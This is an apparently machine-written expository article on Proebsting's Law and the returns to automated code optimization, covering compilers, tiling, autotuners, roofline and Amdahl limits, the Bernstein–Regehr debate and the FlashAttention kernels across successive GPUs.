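# Proebsting's Law and the Returns to Automated Code Optimization

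## How code is optimized automatically and how gains are measured

Automated code optimization is the use of software to make other software run faster without changing its results. The oldest and most common tool is the compiler, which translates the source code a programmer writes into machine instructions and rearranges the work to save time. Other tools developed since the 1990s include programs that generate many versions of a routine and time them, languages that separate what to compute from how to compute it, and, more recently, language models that write code for graphics processors (GPUs).

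People disagree about how much these tools have improved performance. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half-jokingly, that compiler improvements double the speed of programs only every 18 years, a claim now known as Proebsting's Law. Judging it requires a few terms and two calculations, and a single example computation can illustrate nearly all of them.

### One computation, many programs

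Matrix multiplication takes two tables of numbers, A and B, each with N rows and N columns, and produces a third, C. Every entry of C is a sum of N products, so the whole job needs N³ multiplications and about as many additions. The plain program is three nested loops:

```
for i in 0 .. N-1:
  for j in 0 .. N-1:
    for k in 0 .. N-1:
      C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

Doing the same arithmetic in a different order can make a program faster. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) reports timings for multiplying 4096 × 4096 matrices. The loops took 21,042 seconds in Python, nearly six hours, and 1,156 seconds in C. Changing the order of the loops in the C version cut the time to 178 seconds. Switching on the compiler's optimization flags then cut it to 55 seconds, a further 3.3-fold speedup without further work by the programmer.

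Those flags select an optimization level. GCC's *Optimization Levels*, a manual page for a widely used free compiler, describes -O0 as almost no optimization, -O1 as moderate and -O2 as full. Level -O3 adds more aggressive inlining, which copies the body of a subroutine to the place that calls it, and tries to vectorize loops, so that one instruction handles several numbers. Programs compiled at -O3 are often larger, which may make them run more slowly. The manual also warns that many other compilers optimize substantially even at their "no optimization" setting. A claimed speedup depends on how well the baseline, the existing implementation, was optimized, and -O0 is a very easy baseline to beat.

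A compiler such as GCC optimizes a program in a series of passes, each of which rewrites the program and leaves it in a consistent state. Hall, Oancea and colleagues point out in *Scheduling Languages* (2024) that the rules a pass uses to decide what to change are opaque to users and even to most compiler developers. Compilers can still produce very fast code. The lecture notes *ATLAS Library Generator* (2017) show Intel's compiler for the Itanium chip reaching 92% of peak on matrix multiplication at -O3, where percent of peak is the measured arithmetic speed divided by the fastest speed the chip can reach. Schardl's 55-second version reached 0.3%. These figures don't compare the compilers fairly, because Schardl's version still ran on only one core of a machine with many. But Intel's -O3 included tiling, which matters more than almost any other transformation for matrix multiplication.

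### Why tiling saves memory traffic

A processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and fetches everything else from slower memory in lines of several neighbouring numbers. Each fetch is a cache miss. The three-loop program uses the cache badly because it reads down a column of B for every entry of C, and the cache has discarded that column by the time the program needs it again.

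The tiled program cuts the matrices into square blocks of side t and multiplies block by block:

```
for ii, jj, kk in steps of t:
  for i in ii .. ii+t-1:
    for j in jj .. jj+t-1:
      for k in kk .. kk+t-1:
        C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

If one t × t block from each of the three matrices fits in the cache at the same time, the program can load 3t² numbers and do t³ multiplications before loading more. If a cache line holds L numbers, each block multiplication causes 3t²/L misses. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes (N/t)³ block multiplications, so the total is 3N³/(tL) misses. Doubling t halves the memory traffic, as long as the three blocks still fit in the cache.

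The lecture notes use a Pentium III with a 16-kilobyte cache, which holds 2,048 numbers in lines of four. The largest tile that fits has side 26. At N = 1,300, the tiled program performs 125,000 block multiplications with 507 misses each, or about 63 million misses. The plain program misses on every read of B and every fourth read of A, for about 2.7 billion misses. These counts are idealized, since address collisions cause further misses in real caches, but the ratio of 43 gives a fair idea of how much tiling reduces misses.

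The same trick works on GPUs, where a routine that does one heavy computation is called a kernel and runs across many threads at once. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, describes the usual scheme in its developer material. Each group of threads takes one tile of C, steps through the matching tiles of A and B, adds up the products, and writes the finished tile to main memory. The tutorial *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* calculates the memory traffic for N = 4092 with 4-byte numbers. Any program must move at least 268 megabytes. The kernel in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's expert-tuned library, loads about 500 megabytes. A program that fetched both factors again for every multiplication would read roughly 548 gigabytes.

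### Templates, schedules and autotuners

An expert can write the tiled loops once and leave t to be chosen later by a person or a program. Code written this way is called a template, and most templates have several values left to choose. Hall and colleagues reproduce an early example for the tool Orio with three unrolling factors, each ranging from 1 to 32. An unrolling factor is the number of loop steps to write out in a row. The three factors give 32,768 combinations, of which only 165 satisfy the template's own limit on registers, the chip's fastest storage.

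A schedule goes further than a template by describing the order, tiling, storage and parallelism of a computation separately from the computation itself. In CHiLL, one of the early systems that Hall and colleagues survey, the schedule for matrix multiplication is eight lines long: one reorders the loops, three tile them, two copy tiles into buffers, and two unroll. An expert can try a different strategy by editing those lines without rewriting the loops.

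An autotuner automatically generates many versions of a routine, times or scores them on the target machine, and keeps the fastest. ATLAS, a generator of matrix libraries, made the idea popular. The set of versions a tool can generate is its search space, and *ATLAS Library Generator* states that this space must contain the best version or one close to it in speed. An autotuner that varies only t will find the best t but not a different algorithm.

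### The roofline: a limit on one kernel

However good the search, a kernel cannot outrun the chip. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, put that limit into one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. The two terms in the formula are equal at the ridge point, where the intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A kernel with lower intensity is memory-bound, so its running time depends on the bytes it moves, while a kernel with higher intensity is compute-bound.

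NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, and lists its bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bytes a second. The ridge is therefore about 208 operations per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives ridges of 295 for NVIDIA's earlier H100 and 281 for its B200. The inputs to any quoted roofline are worth checking. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, uses 22 trillion bytes a second for Rubin, which would lower the ridge to 182. Chip makers also advertise "sparse" arithmetic rates that apply only when many of the numbers are zero, and *TileMaxSim* (2026) notes that using the sparse rate by mistake raises the H100's ridge from 295 to 591.

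Multiplying two 8192 × 8192 matrices on Rubin takes 1.1 trillion operations. If each number crosses the memory bus once, the traffic is 403 million bytes and the intensity is 2,730 operations per byte, the figure NVIDIA also gives in its performance guide. That is far above the ridge. The arithmetic takes at least 275 microseconds and the memory traffic only 21, so no kernel can finish in less than 275 microseconds. If an existing kernel takes 340 microseconds, no replacement, whether written by a person or a program, can be more than 1.24 times faster.

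Multiplying a matrix by a single vector has an intensity of just under 1, because each number in the matrix is used in only one multiplication and one addition. The roofline on Rubin is then about 19 trillion operations a second, or half a percent of peak, so even a perfect kernel would look very poor if judged by percent of peak alone.

Tiling shows up here too. If every tile comes from main memory, a tile of side t gives t/2 operations per byte in BF16. A tile of side 1 caps the kernel at a quarter of a percent of peak, a tile of side 128 at 31%, and only a side of about 417 reaches the ridge. (In practice a second cache catches many of the repeated loads, so smaller tiles do well enough.)

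A score based on the roofline can rise much more than a program's speed, because the roofline depends on the bytes that the particular program moves. *CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates model-written kernels by achieved speed divided by attainable speed. After language models refined one small kernel on an A40 GPU, its score rose from 0.4% to 78.6%, but its arithmetic speed rose only 2.6 times, from 115 to 295 billion operations a second. Most of the increase in the score came from a fall in attainable speed, from about 29,000 billion operations a second to under 400 billion, because the two versions had different measured intensities.

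### Amdahl's law: a limit on the whole program

Users wait for the whole program, and a kernel is only part of it. If an operation takes a share s of the program's running time and becomes σ times faster, the running time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). Summing these savings over all operations gives the form of Amdahl's law that Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) apply to GPU code in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*

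Suppose matrix multiplication takes 40% of a program's time and a new kernel makes it 1.235 times as fast. The saving is 0.40 × (1 − 1/1.235), or 7.6% of the program's time. (Agarwal and colleagues print 9% for this case, but their own formula gives 7.6%.) Doubling the speed of another operation that takes 10% of the time saves 5% more, for a total of 12.6%, so the program runs 1.14 times as fast. If matrix multiplication had taken only 3% of the time, the same kernel would have saved 0.6%, and no kernel could have saved more than 3%.

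Faster kernels often speed up the whole model very little. *KernelOPT* (2026), which describes a system that tunes GPU kernels with a language model, reports several cases in which a kernel ran faster in isolation but the full model sped up little or not at all. Its experiments did not measure each kernel's share of the running time, so Amdahl's law is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

### What "saturation" can mean

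Saturation is the point at which further effort adds little, and people use the word for situations that call for quite different responses.

A tool may stop finding gains because it has exhausted its search space. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 tile configurations on each of nine kernels written by a language model. The total gain was 1.2%, and on seven of the nine the original configuration was already the best or within 2% of it. None of the kernels that had been slower than the existing implementation overtook it. Faster code therefore existed, but changing the tile sizes did not produce it.

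The code may also be close to the hardware limit already. The same team looked at the optimizer step, which updates a neural network's parameters during training. This step must move 6 bytes for each of 14.7 billion parameters, or 88 gigabytes in total. That takes 59 milliseconds at a realistic bandwidth of 1.5 trillion bytes a second, and the measured time was 56 milliseconds. A better search is useless here because only moving less data or using faster memory would help.

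Gains can shrink from one tool to the next for different reasons. Suppose three successive tools speed up the same program on the same machine by 2 times, then 1.3, then 1.05. The cause of the decline can't be determined from these speedups alone. If the last version runs at 95% of the roofline, the hardware is the reason. If it runs at 40%, it is more likely that all three tools search much the same space, and a tool that searches a wider one might produce larger gains again.

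### One-time and recurring gains

When a series flattens, it is also unclear what a rate of progress means. Some gains last but happen only once, such as Schardl's factor of 3.3 from turning on the optimization flags. A doubling time is meaningful only for gains that recur.

The trouble is that the formula for a doubling time accepts either. A total gain G over Y years gives a doubling time of Y / log₂ G. Put in the one-time factor of 3.3 and the answer depends entirely on the period somebody chooses to spread it over:

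| Years in the window | Fitted doubling time | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 years | 12.7% |
| 20 | 11.6 years | 6.2% |
| 40 | 23.2 years | 3.0% |

All three rows describe the same event. Each also implies that another doubling will follow, but there is no evidence for this. Fitting a rate requires measurements at several dates, with continued gains between them.

New hardware makes the distinction less clear. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that used the same type of socket and had the same memory bandwidth, but the newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate. The ridge moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A kernel with an intensity of 2 was therefore compute-bound on the old chip but memory-bound on the new one, so tuning that had helped on the old chip no longer addressed the bottleneck. Suppose that on every new chip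 old code drops to half of the roofline and a tool retunes it to reach 90%. The tool then delivers a gain of 1.8 times with each generation, and the gain recurs for anyone who would otherwise have kept the old code. But the code ends each generation at the same 90% of the roofline, so the long-run growth comes from the hardware.

### Where the views part

One view is that gains from automated optimization are small and shrinking, because decent tools soon capture most of what is available. Another is that the gains return with each new machine, because old code runs far below what the new chip can do. A third is that language models are fundamentally different from earlier tools, because they can write versions of a program that no expert has put into a search space.

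Measurements can address much of this disagreement. How much faster do newer compilers make the same programs on the same machine? When autotuners stopped improving, had they tried every version available to them, or had the code reached the hardware's limits? Did later systems that widened the search find faster code, or mostly the same code with less human labour? Are model-written kernels still faster when the baseline is a vendor library? How much of a real program's running time can any of these tools still save?

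## The case that compiler optimization yields little: Proebsting's Law

The view that compiler optimization yields little takes its name from a joke about Moore's Law, the observation that chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months. Todd Proebsting made the joke in 1998, according to *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), and set it out on a web page headed "Compiler Advances Double Computing Power Every 18 Years". The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reprints the few sentences of text. Proebsting calls the claim "depressing", supports it with a thought experiment and ends the calculation with "QED".

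Proebsting ends the page by suggesting that if optimization adds so little, perhaps research on programming languages should concentrate on something else. He wrote that programmer productivity might be "a more fruitful arena".

### Deriving the 18 years

Run a favourite set of benchmark programs twice, Proebsting suggests, once compiled with optimizations and once without. The ratio of the two running times is then the whole contribution of compiler optimization. Proebsting assumes a ratio R of about 4 for typical programs and a research effort lasting Y = 36 years:

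doubling time = Y / log₂ R = 36 / 2 = 18 years

yearly gain = R^(1/Y) − 1 = 4^(1/36) − 1 = 3.9%

Proebsting rounds this to 4% a year and compares it with roughly 60% a year for hardware, or a doubling every 18 months.

Proebsting measured neither input. According to Scott, Proebsting chose 4 and 36 to get a result of 18 years, to match the 18 months in Moore's Law. Different inputs would give a different doubling time. Scott, for instance, dates the start of compiler research to 1955, which made the field 45 years old when Scott was writing.

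| Years of research | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 | R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 years | 18.9 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 36 | 36 years | 22.7 years | 18 years | 12 years |
| 45 | 45 years | 28.4 years | 22.5 years | 15 years |

The doubling time grows in proportion to the number of years but shrinks only with the logarithm of the speedup, so even an optimizer that delivered twice the speedup Proebsting assumed would cut the doubling time only from 18 years to 12. To keep pace with hardware whose performance doubled every 18 months, compilers would have needed 24 doublings in 36 years, a factor of nearly 17 million. The contrast with 1990s hardware therefore holds for any plausible inputs.

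The yearly rate is much less reliable, because Proebsting spread a single total evenly over the whole period. If compilers had reached a factor of 3 within the first ten years and gone from 3 to 4 over the next 26, the total would be the same, but the recent rate would be 1.1% a year, a doubling every 63 years.

Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, reject comparing optimized with unoptimized code as a test of the law, because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott points out that even at -O0, the DEC C compiler still improves short sequences of instructions and chooses instructions by estimated cost. If code compiled at -O0 has improved over the decades, the comparison understates what compilers have contributed in total. Lopes and Regehr nevertheless think 4% a year probably overstates the gains from compiler optimization. A proper test would hold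 the machine and the benchmarks fixed and change only the compiler, which they consider easy over a few years and difficult over longer periods.

Most attempts to measure the law have found smaller gains than it predicts. Scott ran Proebsting's experiment and got a ratio of 3.3 on integer programs and a higher one on scientific programs. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares its title with Scott's report, found gains of only 10–20% from a decade of compiler releases.

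### Productivity instead of speed

Proebsting returned to the theme in a talk four years later, when he managed a programming-language group at Microsoft Research. The slides, *Disruptive Programming Language Technologies* (Proebsting, 2002), open with the questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming asked new colleagues at Bell Labs, which were what they were working on, what the most important open problem in their field was, and why the two weren't the same. Proebsting called compiler optimization the *least* important open problem in programming languages. He said the most important was helping programmers write correct programs quickly and easily.

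The slides give two reasons for the low ranking: "Moore's Law suffices", and algorithms and design make the big difference. They also include a challenge to name one significant software product that needed compiler optimization to be viable.

When jjwiseman (2005) posted the challenge on a blog, in *The Least Important Open Problem in Programming Languages*, readers suggested the Doom games, Google's server farms and Java. The games are a weak example. Another reader, Kragen Sitaker, noted that video player developers write the critical parts in assembly language, and suspected that game developers do the same. Java is a better example, and it is central to the disagreement. One reader credited the HotSpot compiler with making Java viable for many people who he or she thought had found it unviable before. Proebsting's slides instead present safe, garbage-collected languages as slow technologies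 that won because they made programmers productive, while Moore's Law made up for their slowness "for free".

A third reader, Larry Clapp, replied that probably no product would have failed without the -O3 flag, but that most would have failed without the past forty years of compiler research. Sitaker concluded that optimization mainly lets people do the same things with less effort, because programs written in a more natural way become fast enough to use. If so, the problems Proebsting considered least and most important overlap a good deal.

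The claim that "Moore's Law suffices" became less convincing as growth in single-program performance slowed. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, put the growth in processor performance at 40–50% a year over three decades and argued that multicore chips had ended it for sequential programs, which run one step after another on a single core. Ten years later, the computer architect David Patterson told a conference that single-program performance had grown by only 3% in the previous year, according to Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). A fourfold speedup from a compiler equals just under three years of hardware improvement at 60% a year, but 47 years at 3%. Parallel hardware kept improving, but a sequential program gains nothing from more cores until a person or a tool reorganizes it to use them.

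*Yannis's Law* (2003) claims that programmer productivity, Proebsting's preferred research field, doubles every six years. It describes Proebsting's Law as intended "to provoke, rather than predict". Its evidence is a small indexing program that, by a 1972 estimate, would take a good programmer a week or two. By 2003 a good programmer should have needed only an hour or two. That is a 40-fold gain in 31 years, or about 12.5% a year, three times Proebsting's figure for compilers. But the derivation has the same weakness as Proebsting's, since it spreads a single estimated ratio over the whole period, and nobody timed the programmers. The paper also credits part of the gain to faster machines that let people ignore low-level overheads, so it can't show that productivity grew independently of performance.

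Proebsting's comparison also leaves out cost, and a small yearly gain can be a good investment if it costs little enough. In *Compilers*, a talk from IBM's Toronto laboratory intended to refute the law, Stoodley (2003) gave order-of-magnitude costs of $1 billion for a new chip-making process, $100 million for a new processor architecture and $2 million for a new compiler. At Proebsting's rates, hardware doubled performance twelve times for every doubling from compilers, but on Stoodley's figures a new process and architecture together cost 550 times as much as a new compiler. This cost comparison is very rough, because the figures are for single projects and not for yearly spending. Stoodley also complained that processor designers kept building ideas from compilers into chips. If so, some of the compiler researchers' work is counted as progress in hardware.

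### Bernstein's hot and cold code

Proebsting thought that speed would need no special attention. In *The death of optimizing compilers* (2015), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein took nearly the opposite view of speed. He argued that it still matters, that users still wait for their computers, and that general-purpose compilers are the wrong tool for the code that causes the delays.

The argument begins with what people do when processors get faster, which is to process more data. Bernstein's example is a program that opens a file, displays it and cleans up. Each time the processor doubles in speed, the user moves to a file that takes twice as much work to display:

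| Step | Opening | Displaying | Cleaning up | Share spent displaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old processor | 400 ms | 800 ms | 400 ms | 50% |
| After one doubling | 200 ms | 800 ms | 200 ms | 67% |
| After two | 100 ms | 800 ms | 100 ms | 80% |
| After three | 50 ms | 800 ms | 50 ms | 89% |

The same thing happens within the display routine, where a few inner loops handle most of the data. Over time a small amount of hot code takes nearly all the running time, and everything else becomes cold. The standard objection is that many applications have flat profiles, with their running time spread over many functions. Bernstein dismissed this objection as obsolete.

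Real profiles can test this premise. John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, began his reply, the blog post *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, by disputing it. He cited Daniel Berlin, a compiler engineer at Google, who he said had looked at the data and disagreed with the premise. A commenter called Anton objected that Berlin's post contained claims but no data. Another commenter, Svilen Kanev, whose team had collected profiles from across Google's servers, pointed to the team's published paper showing how flat those profiles were. A third commenter read its charts as showing that the top 400 functions took 80% of the time.

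That is an average of 0.2% each. An expert who doubled the speed of an average function in this group would save 0.1% of the total. A compiler that made all 400 functions 5% faster would save 3.8%, the same as 38 such rewrites.

One reader of the exchange thought the finding irrelevant, because mature software has a flat profile when engineers have already fixed its hot spots. That may well be how Google's profiles became flat, but Bernstein's conclusion still doesn't follow, because the remaining time is spent in the middle ground that he assumed was disappearing. His premise is wrong for large, mature server software, though it is much more plausible for encryption, video or matrix arithmetic, where a few loops process enormous amounts of data.

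### Experts against compilers

Bernstein's next premise is that experts beat compilers on hot code. The main example is ChaCha20, a cipher for encrypting web traffic. Cloudflare, which served more than a million encrypted sites, ran a version in assembly language that its engineer Vlad Krasnov and others had tuned for the company's Intel processors. Bernstein also quotes Mike Pall, the author of the fast Lua implementation LuaJIT, who thought that even the most advanced C compilers could not be expected to match an interpreter loop written by hand. (Someone who attended the talk pointed out under Regehr's post that LuaJIT is itself an optimizing compiler.)

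These accounts come from people who are very good at assembly language, but they don't include timings. Anton's comment does. Rewriting the source of one small program with techniques from a 1982 textbook made it 2.7 times as fast as the original compiled with GCC 5.2 at -O3. Moving to assembly language, with help from others, gave another factor of 2. The 2022 post also tests vectorization on four simple data filters, all loops without branches. The Clang 11 compiler vectorized none of them, and GCC 10 vectorized one.

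The premise holds for much hot code, but not all of it, since Intel's compiler reached 92% of peak on matrix multiplication. Where an expert's version runs several times faster on the same chip, the compiler is limited by the range of programs it considers and the time it has to choose among them, not by the hardware. Lopes and Regehr describe an optimizing compiler as having to solve intractable search problems in very little time. The order of its passes matters because one transformation may enable or block another. A transformation that helps numerical code may also be useless or harmful elsewhere.

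Some rewrites fall outside a compiler's job. Bernstein asks why no compiler replaces bubble sort, a slow sorting method, with the much faster mergesort. One reason is that mergesort usually needs extra memory, and a compiler cannot determine whether the programmer chose bubble sort to avoid using it.

Regehr accepts that some hot code needs hand-tuning but argues that this doesn't count against compilers. People who can do this well are scarce and expensive, and hand-tuned code costs more to maintain than portable source. If a compiler speeds up everything by 50%, far fewer routines miss their performance targets and need an expert.

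Language models may weaken the point about scarcity. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* quotes the programmer Michael Malis on just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs. Malis thinks they are rare because they used to be too hard to write to be worthwhile, and that language models have made them much easier to write. Easier access to expertise would help Bernstein's case in one respect, because more code would be worth tuning individually, but one of the first things Malis wants to build with language models is more compilers.

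### Cold code and distant machines

Even if experts optimize the hot code, the case against optimizing compilers holds only if cold code isn't worth optimizing. Bernstein considers almost all code cold and would compile it with optimization turned off. As far as speed goes, cold code is almost by definition not worth optimizing, since speeding up code that rarely runs can't save much time.

Code size matters even for cold code, which occupies storage whether or not it runs. Regehr notes that most of the world's computers are small embedded devices, many of them short of storage, and that without optimization manufacturers would have to buy chips with more memory. In an example from the 2022 post, Clang 11 compiled a graphics library of 8,500 lines to 215 kilobytes of machine code without optimization and 74 kilobytes when optimizing for size.

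Regehr's other objection is that as more software moves to higher-level languages, more of it will need an optimizer to run acceptably. Unoptimized C may be tolerable because C is fairly close to the machine, but higher-level languages depend on the optimizer to remove layers of abstraction that exist for the programmer's convenience.

Bernstein's last premise is that general-purpose compilers are "falling farther and farther behind" what modern processors can do, in the words of the talk abstract quoted in *The Death of Optimizing Compilers* (2015). The slides attribute this to a growing difference between the actual machine and the one the source language describes. An ordinary C loop specifies one operation after another, while the processor has vector instructions and several cores. The mechanism is convincing, but Bernstein's evidence for the trend consists of examples that each come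 from a single point in time. Establishing that the gap is widening would require comparing expert code with compiled code on successive generations of chips.

Bernstein's abstract points to the growing dominance of domain-specific tools, and he did not propose that everyone go back to writing assembly by hand. One of his closing slides, as quoted by a commenter on Regehr's post, imagines a programmer who writes a clean but possibly slow program and then interactively specifies the transformations that make it fast. This is very close to a schedule. It is also an optimizing compiler, as the listener who had made the remark about LuaJIT objected. Bernstein's argument challenges only compilers that get no help from an expert and have to treat every kind of program alike.

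### Pugh's threefold speedup

William Pugh, another compiler researcher, has been cited on both sides of this debate. According to Scott, Pugh holds that code optimization is relevant because nobody will give up a speedup of 3.3, and that research on it is also relevant, especially where it lets programmers use high-level language features efficiently. Lopes and Regehr cite the same text, along with Bernstein's slides, as an argument that optimizers are not worth working on, and add that perhaps neither argument was serious.

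The title of Pugh's piece, *Is Code Optimization (Research) Relevant?*, suggests how both readings could arise, because it asks two questions at once. One is whether people should use optimizing compilers, and a threefold speedup from a compiler flag settles that. The other is whether further research will add much, and the threefold speedup has no bearing on it, since users would keep what they have even if all research stopped tomorrow. Scott's account has Pugh answering yes to both, which is hard to square with the other citation. (The figure of 3.3 is also Scott's own measured average, so the wording may owe something to Scott.)

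Pugh's remark about high-level features, as Scott gives it, is the better answer to Proebsting. People wrote the programs in a benchmark suite with existing compilers in mind, and they avoided whatever ran too slowly. An optimization that makes a convenient but slow style of programming fast enough to use may barely speed up those programs. Proebsting's experiment would then show almost no gain, even though the optimization would serve the goal he wanted researchers to pursue.

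## The case that gains return with each new machine

Proebsting's experiment times two versions of a program on one machine, but people keep programs much longer than machines. Code tuned for one chip is often badly tuned for the next. A tool that retunes code with little effort can therefore speed it up again on every new chip, and an experiment on a single machine counts that gain only once.

ATLAS, a generator of matrix libraries, was originally meant to let software keep pace with new hardware under Moore's Law. In *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000) argued that an optimization relies on details of one chip and can slow the program down on another. Experts needed months to tune a library by hand, by which time the chip was usually "well on its way towards obsolescence", whereas ATLAS was meant to do the job in hours.

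New compilers can also make retuning worthwhile. The first GCC release for the UltraSparc could use only 16 of the chip's 32 floating-point registers, so the fastest version ATLAS found used about 16. A later release could use all 32, and ATLAS found a faster version by running its search again, whereas a team tuning by hand would have had to write the library a second time.

Whaley and colleagues distinguished two ways for a tool to adapt. It can change numbers in fixed code, such as the tile size, or it can generate different code, for instance to use a chip's combined multiply-and-add instruction. They warned that the tool has built-in assumptions about the hardware in both cases. Those assumptions have often failed on recent GPUs.

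### How well tuning carries over

In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (2025), Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica at IBM tuned an attention kernel, a central routine in language models, separately for NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250, then swapped the settings. Performance fell by at least 20%, and in the worst case the kernel kept only 7% of its speed. Some settings didn't work on the other chip at all.

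The same study includes a second kernel, which normalizes the numbers passing through a network. Expert programmers had written the existing version mainly for the A100. On that chip, an autotuned kernel reached 91–98% of the expert version's speed in most cases, but only 60–90% on small inputs. On the MI250, the autotuned kernel was more than 20% faster on average than an automatic translation of the expert code.

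*Portable to Efficient* (2026) describes kernels for a matrix decomposition on seven GPUs from four manufacturers. The kernels ran 2 to 7 times as fast with the best settings as with the median ones. This range exaggerates the value of tuning, since nobody would deliberately choose the median settings, but the best settings were also faster than an expert's earlier choice on nearly every GPU.

*A Few Fit Most* (Hochgraf and Pai, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It used timings of matrix-multiplication kernels from the library CLBlast to pick a small set of versions that would do well on many GPUs. The set often came within 10% of the theoretical maximum, and it matched autotuning on GPUs that weren't used in the selection. Even if a single tuned version carries over badly to a new chip, a well-chosen handful may carry over well enough to make retuning unnecessary. But all the versions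 came from one existing library, and such a set can't use instructions newer than its code.

### Attention from the A100 to Blackwell

Attention is a good test of the argument because largely the same group of experts has rewritten one kernel for successive chips. The operation combines information from different positions in a text. It takes three matrices, Q, K and V, each with d columns and N rows, one per position. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives an N × N table of scores. Softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the row's exponentials. Multiplying the weights by V gives the output.

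The table of scores is the difficulty. At N = 8192 it takes up 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format, against 2 megabytes for Q if d is 128, and a simple implementation writes it to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, avoids this by tiling. It handles a block of columns at a time and keeps a running maximum m, a running total ℓ and an unfinished output O for each row:

```
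m_new = max(m_old, largest new score)
l_new = exp(m_old - m_new) * l_old + sum(exp(scores - m_new))
O_new = exp(m_old - m_new) * O_old + exp(scores - m_new) * V_block
```

Dividing O by ℓ at the end gives the exact answer.

Dao (2023) reports in *FlashAttention-2* that the first version of FlashAttention reached 25–40% of the A100's peak throughput and the second reached 50–73%. An operation outside matrix multiplication took 16 times as long there as one inside it, so Dao removed some of the outside operations, for example by leaving a division until the end of the loop. Dao also spread the work on long sequences over more of the chip and reduced the data that groups of threads exchanged. The A100 was already three years old, so this doubling didn't come from a new machine. It fits the complaint about obsolescence, since NVIDIA had documented the A100's successor, the H100, the year before.

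A year later, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) reported in *FlashAttention-3* that version 2 reached only 35% of peak on the H100, where good matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. At 35% of peak, the old code did about 346 trillion operations a second, compared with at most 228 trillion on the A100. Its speed had risen about 1.5 times, while the hardware's peak had risen 3.2 times.

One reason was that version 2 still used the A100's matrix instructions. Another was that the H100 could do 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With d = 128, every score needs 512 matrix operations and one exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work. A kernel that does one and then the other can't exceed about two-thirds of peak.

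In version 3, one group of threads computed exponentials while another multiplied matrices, and then they swapped. Other threads only fetched data. The kernel reached up to 740 trillion operations a second, or 75% of peak. In a test where it ran at 661 trillion, removing either the overlap or the separate fetching threads lowered the speed by 12–14%. Much of the gain over version 2 therefore probably came from the H100's own matrix instructions.

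The B200, a chip in NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, more than doubled the H100's matrix rate. Each of its cores computes exponentials no faster than before, and the bandwidth of the cores' on-chip shared memory also stayed the same. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the kernel around this imbalance. They calculated that on the B200, a tile of 128 × 128 scores needs 1,024 clock cycles of matrix work and 1,024 cycles of exponentials. On the H100, the matrix work would have taken 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials.

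Version 3 has no percent-of-peak figure for the B200 because it uses the H100's matrix instructions, which don't run there. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated a port of version 3 with Blackwell instructions substituted, and version 4 still performed better.

Zadouri and colleagues relieved the exponential unit by computing 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. At 25%, the exponential unit's work falls from 1,024 cycles to 768. A cubic polynomial has about 600 times the error of the hardware instruction, but rounding the result to BF16 introduces a much larger error than either. The new kernel also skips the rescaling by exp(m_old − m_new) unless the correction exceeds a factor of 256. Shared memory was the bottleneck in the backward pass, which training requires, so they kept more results in a new on-chip memory and had pairs of thread groups share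 their inputs. Version 4 ran at up to 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71% of peak.

| Chip, with year of launch or documentation | Older code | Rewritten code | Date of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Version 1: 25–40% of peak | Version 2: 50–73% | July 2023 |
| H100 (2022) | Version 2: 35% | Version 3: up to 75% | July 2024 |
| B200 (2024) | Version 3: does not run | Version 4: up to 71% | Code about July 2025, paper March 2026 |

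Ringlein and colleagues say the adaptation to the H100 took over a year. The table may overstate how long users had to wait, because NVIDIA was improving its own library, cuDNN, in the meantime. cuDNN already had an attention kernel for the H100, and version 3 beat it only on medium and long sequences. The developers' blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, reports that version 4 is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as one release of cuDNN in the forward pass on the B200. Later cuDNN releases adopted many of the same techniques and run at a similar speed.

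### Retuning and redesign

Each of these repairs required more than new numbers in an old template. An autotuner could choose what fraction of the exponentials to compute with a polynomial, but only after an expert had thought of using one. When old code reaches only 35% of peak because it lacks the right instructions, a faster search won't help, because the search space doesn't include those instructions.

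Ringlein and colleagues showed that a kernel can be retuned with little effort for chips with similar capabilities. Their attention kernel, about 1,100 lines in the GPU language Triton, reached between 78% and 230% of the speed of expert libraries on the A100 and the MI250 after up to 24 hours of tuning on each. The experts' library for NVIDIA chips has nearly 70,000 lines, and more than 40% of the code had to change for the MI250. Triton did worse on the B200, where version 4 ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel.

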